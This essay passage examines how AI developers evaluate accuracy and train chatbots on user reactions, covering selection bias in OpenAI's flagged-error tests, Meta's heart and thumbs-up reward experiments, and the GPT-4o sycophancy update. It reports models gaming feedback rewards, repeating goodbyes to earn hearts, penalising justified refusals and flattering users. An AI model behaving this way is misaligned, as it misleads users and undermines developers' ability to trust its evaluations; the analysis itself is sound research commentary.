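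OpenAI's two figures for GPT-5.4 differ because one counts false claims and the other counts answers that contain errors. Suppose each answer contains 30 claims, 5% of claims are false, and the errors are independent. About 79% of answers then contain at least one error. If the share of false claims falls by 33%, to 3.35%, about 64% of answers still contain one. That is a fall of only about 18%, because many answers had several errors and lost only some of them. The claim count and starting error rate are invented, but the example shows that both figures can be right, and that the larger one is a poorer guide to how often a user gets an answer with no errors.

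OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes measuring whether a new model's answers in flagged conversations contain any factual error and whether they repeat the error the user flagged. For example, if a user flagged the claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923 and the new model says 1930, the new model has avoided the flagged error but made another. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was largest when the models had little time to reason.

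The second measure comes closer to testing whether a correction worked, but it depends on the user being right. If a user had wrongly flagged the correct date, 1932, as an error, a new model that answered 1932 would seem to repeat a mistake. OpenAI would have to verify each report first to prevent this.

### How choosing old failures favours a new model

OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, with error rates much higher than in ordinary use. The choice of cases can also make a new model look better than an old one when the two are equally accurate.

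Suppose an old model and a new model answer the same 10,000 questions and each gets 500 wrong. They share 200 of these errors. Users of the old model flag 10% of its errors and, to keep things simple, never flag a correct answer.

| Outcome | Questions | Flagged by the old model's users |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 200 | 20 |
| Only the old model wrong | 300 | 30 |
| Only the new model wrong | 300 | 0 |
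| Both models right | 9,200 | 0 |

On the 50 flagged questions, the old model was wrong every time and the new one was wrong 20 times. The new model appears to make 60% fewer errors, although both have an overall error rate of 5%. The test can't include the 300 questions that only the new model gets wrong, because its users haven't had a chance to flag them.

The bias shrinks if the developer asks the old model the same questions again, because some of its errors were due to chance. If the old model then gets 20 of the 50 questions right, the apparent improvement falls from 60% to 33%. The bias also shrinks if the users were complaining about a third model. The Astra card says that the flags came from users of OpenAI's "prior models", which may or may not include GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol could still be at a disadvantage if it shares more errors with those models than Astra does.

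OpenAI's own figures are some evidence that this bias doesn't explain all of the gains. If it were the main cause, the gains should be larger on flagged conversations than on prompts chosen by subject, but they are smaller in all three comparisons in the table. However, the flagged conversations may be harder for every model, which would reduce the gains there, and OpenAI may have chosen some of the high-stakes prompts because older models did badly on them.

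A developer could check by running the test in both directions. After the new model's release, its users will flag some of its errors, and the developer can then put those questions to the old model. In the example, the old model would be wrong on 20 of 50 questions flagged by the new model's users, so each model would look better on the other's failures. A random sample of ordinary conversations would avoid the problem, but reviewers would have to verify many correct answers to find a few errors.

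Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat these tests without the conversations used in them. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* both attribute the figures to the company, so the press coverage isn't independent confirmation.

The results also don't show that user feedback made the models more accurate. OpenAI used the flags to choose test questions, and the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways. To isolate the effect of the flags, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the flagged conversations and one without, and test both on other questions.

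Similar caution applies to the checkers that companies sell to filter or rewrite an assistant's answers. Their benchmark scores don't measure how many errors still reach users in a live product, or how many correct statements automatic correction makes wrong. To find out, someone other than the seller would have to compare answers before and after checking.

### Training on hearts

Meta has published two accounts of using live reactions to train a chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained Meta AI to earn more "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to a message. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose them because they were clearly positive, still numerous at Meta's scale, and more closely linked than thumbs-up ratings to whether new users were still active in their second week.

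They first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the live rate of hearts.

They then trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, giving three versions of the model. They randomly assigned users to the versions and recorded the reactions to at least a million prompts for each version.

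| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million responses | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of successive products. Training for hearts produced more hearts, but the size of the smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million responses. That interval is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many.

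Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one, and the model learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The clearest change in the model was a more cheerful tone.

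The model's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell, which is hard to reconcile with the statement in Han and colleagues' introduction that the model kept its helpfulness and safety. The reward model for hearts also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart when an assistant has just refused to help them.

Han and colleagues didn't report how factual accuracy changed. They recommend using predicted hearts in release decisions only alongside separate checks, including one for factuality, because hearts mainly reflect a positive tone.

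### Why predicted thumbs-up made a poor target

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta's other account, covers AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters. It developed 15 versions of the model and deployed eight to the public, comparing each of these with the existing model in a week-long randomized test. Seven of the eight increased engagement.

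The researchers trained models to predict several user reactions, including a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a reply within 10 minutes. In a small study, the thumbs-up prediction agreed well with the preferences of trained annotators. The researchers still decided against using it as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

- **Delay.** Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over questions.
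- **Endings.** Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- **Uneven subjects.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor could score well by recognizing the subject and ignoring the quality of the answer.
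- **Earlier messages.** The predictor gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed, and too little to the latest response.

The first of these matters most for accuracy. If a user asks how to restart an Alder router, the assistant should ask which edition she owns, but a model trained on predicted thumbs-up might guess instead. The bias towards endings resembles what Kongsilp saw in simulated nightly training, where a few polite goodbyes after failed attempts were enough to ruin a model.

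Nie and colleagues also optimized a reward too hard. A reward model trained on user conversations scored their twelfth version higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the number of people engaging hardly changed and the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. Gao and colleagues had measured the same pattern with artificial "gold" scores, though a single failed version isn't enough to confirm their formula.

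Afterwards, the researchers treated a win rate above 65% or any large gap between the two reward models as a warning sign. They used predicted thumbs-up and replies only to help choose examples for fine-tuning. The next three versions increased engagement again.

A model can learn a bad habit from the conversations it trains on, not only from the reward model. In one test, the researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was imitating earlier messages in the conversation. To stop a model from flattering people, a developer may likewise have to remove flattery from the training conversations as well as fix the reward.

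Engagement doesn't measure accuracy, and the only figures here that relate to knowledge fell. The last version before the public launch scored 79.5% on MMLU, compared with 83.6% for the Llama model it was based on, and 50.5% on a set of maths problems, down from 68.0%. Meta wasn't trying to improve these scores, and they fell before training on public reactions began, so thumbs-up ratings can't have caused the drop. But a developer who tracked only engagement would have missed it.

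### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* in April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* in May.

In the first post, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second post said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the update's other changes.

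OpenAI's usual tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy, because people often like a model that flatters them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company released the model based on the other results.

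OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let some users try new models early and comment on them. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as hallucination or deception, even if the A/B test results were good. Both posts are about flattery and excessive agreement, and neither gives a figure for any increase in factual errors from the update.
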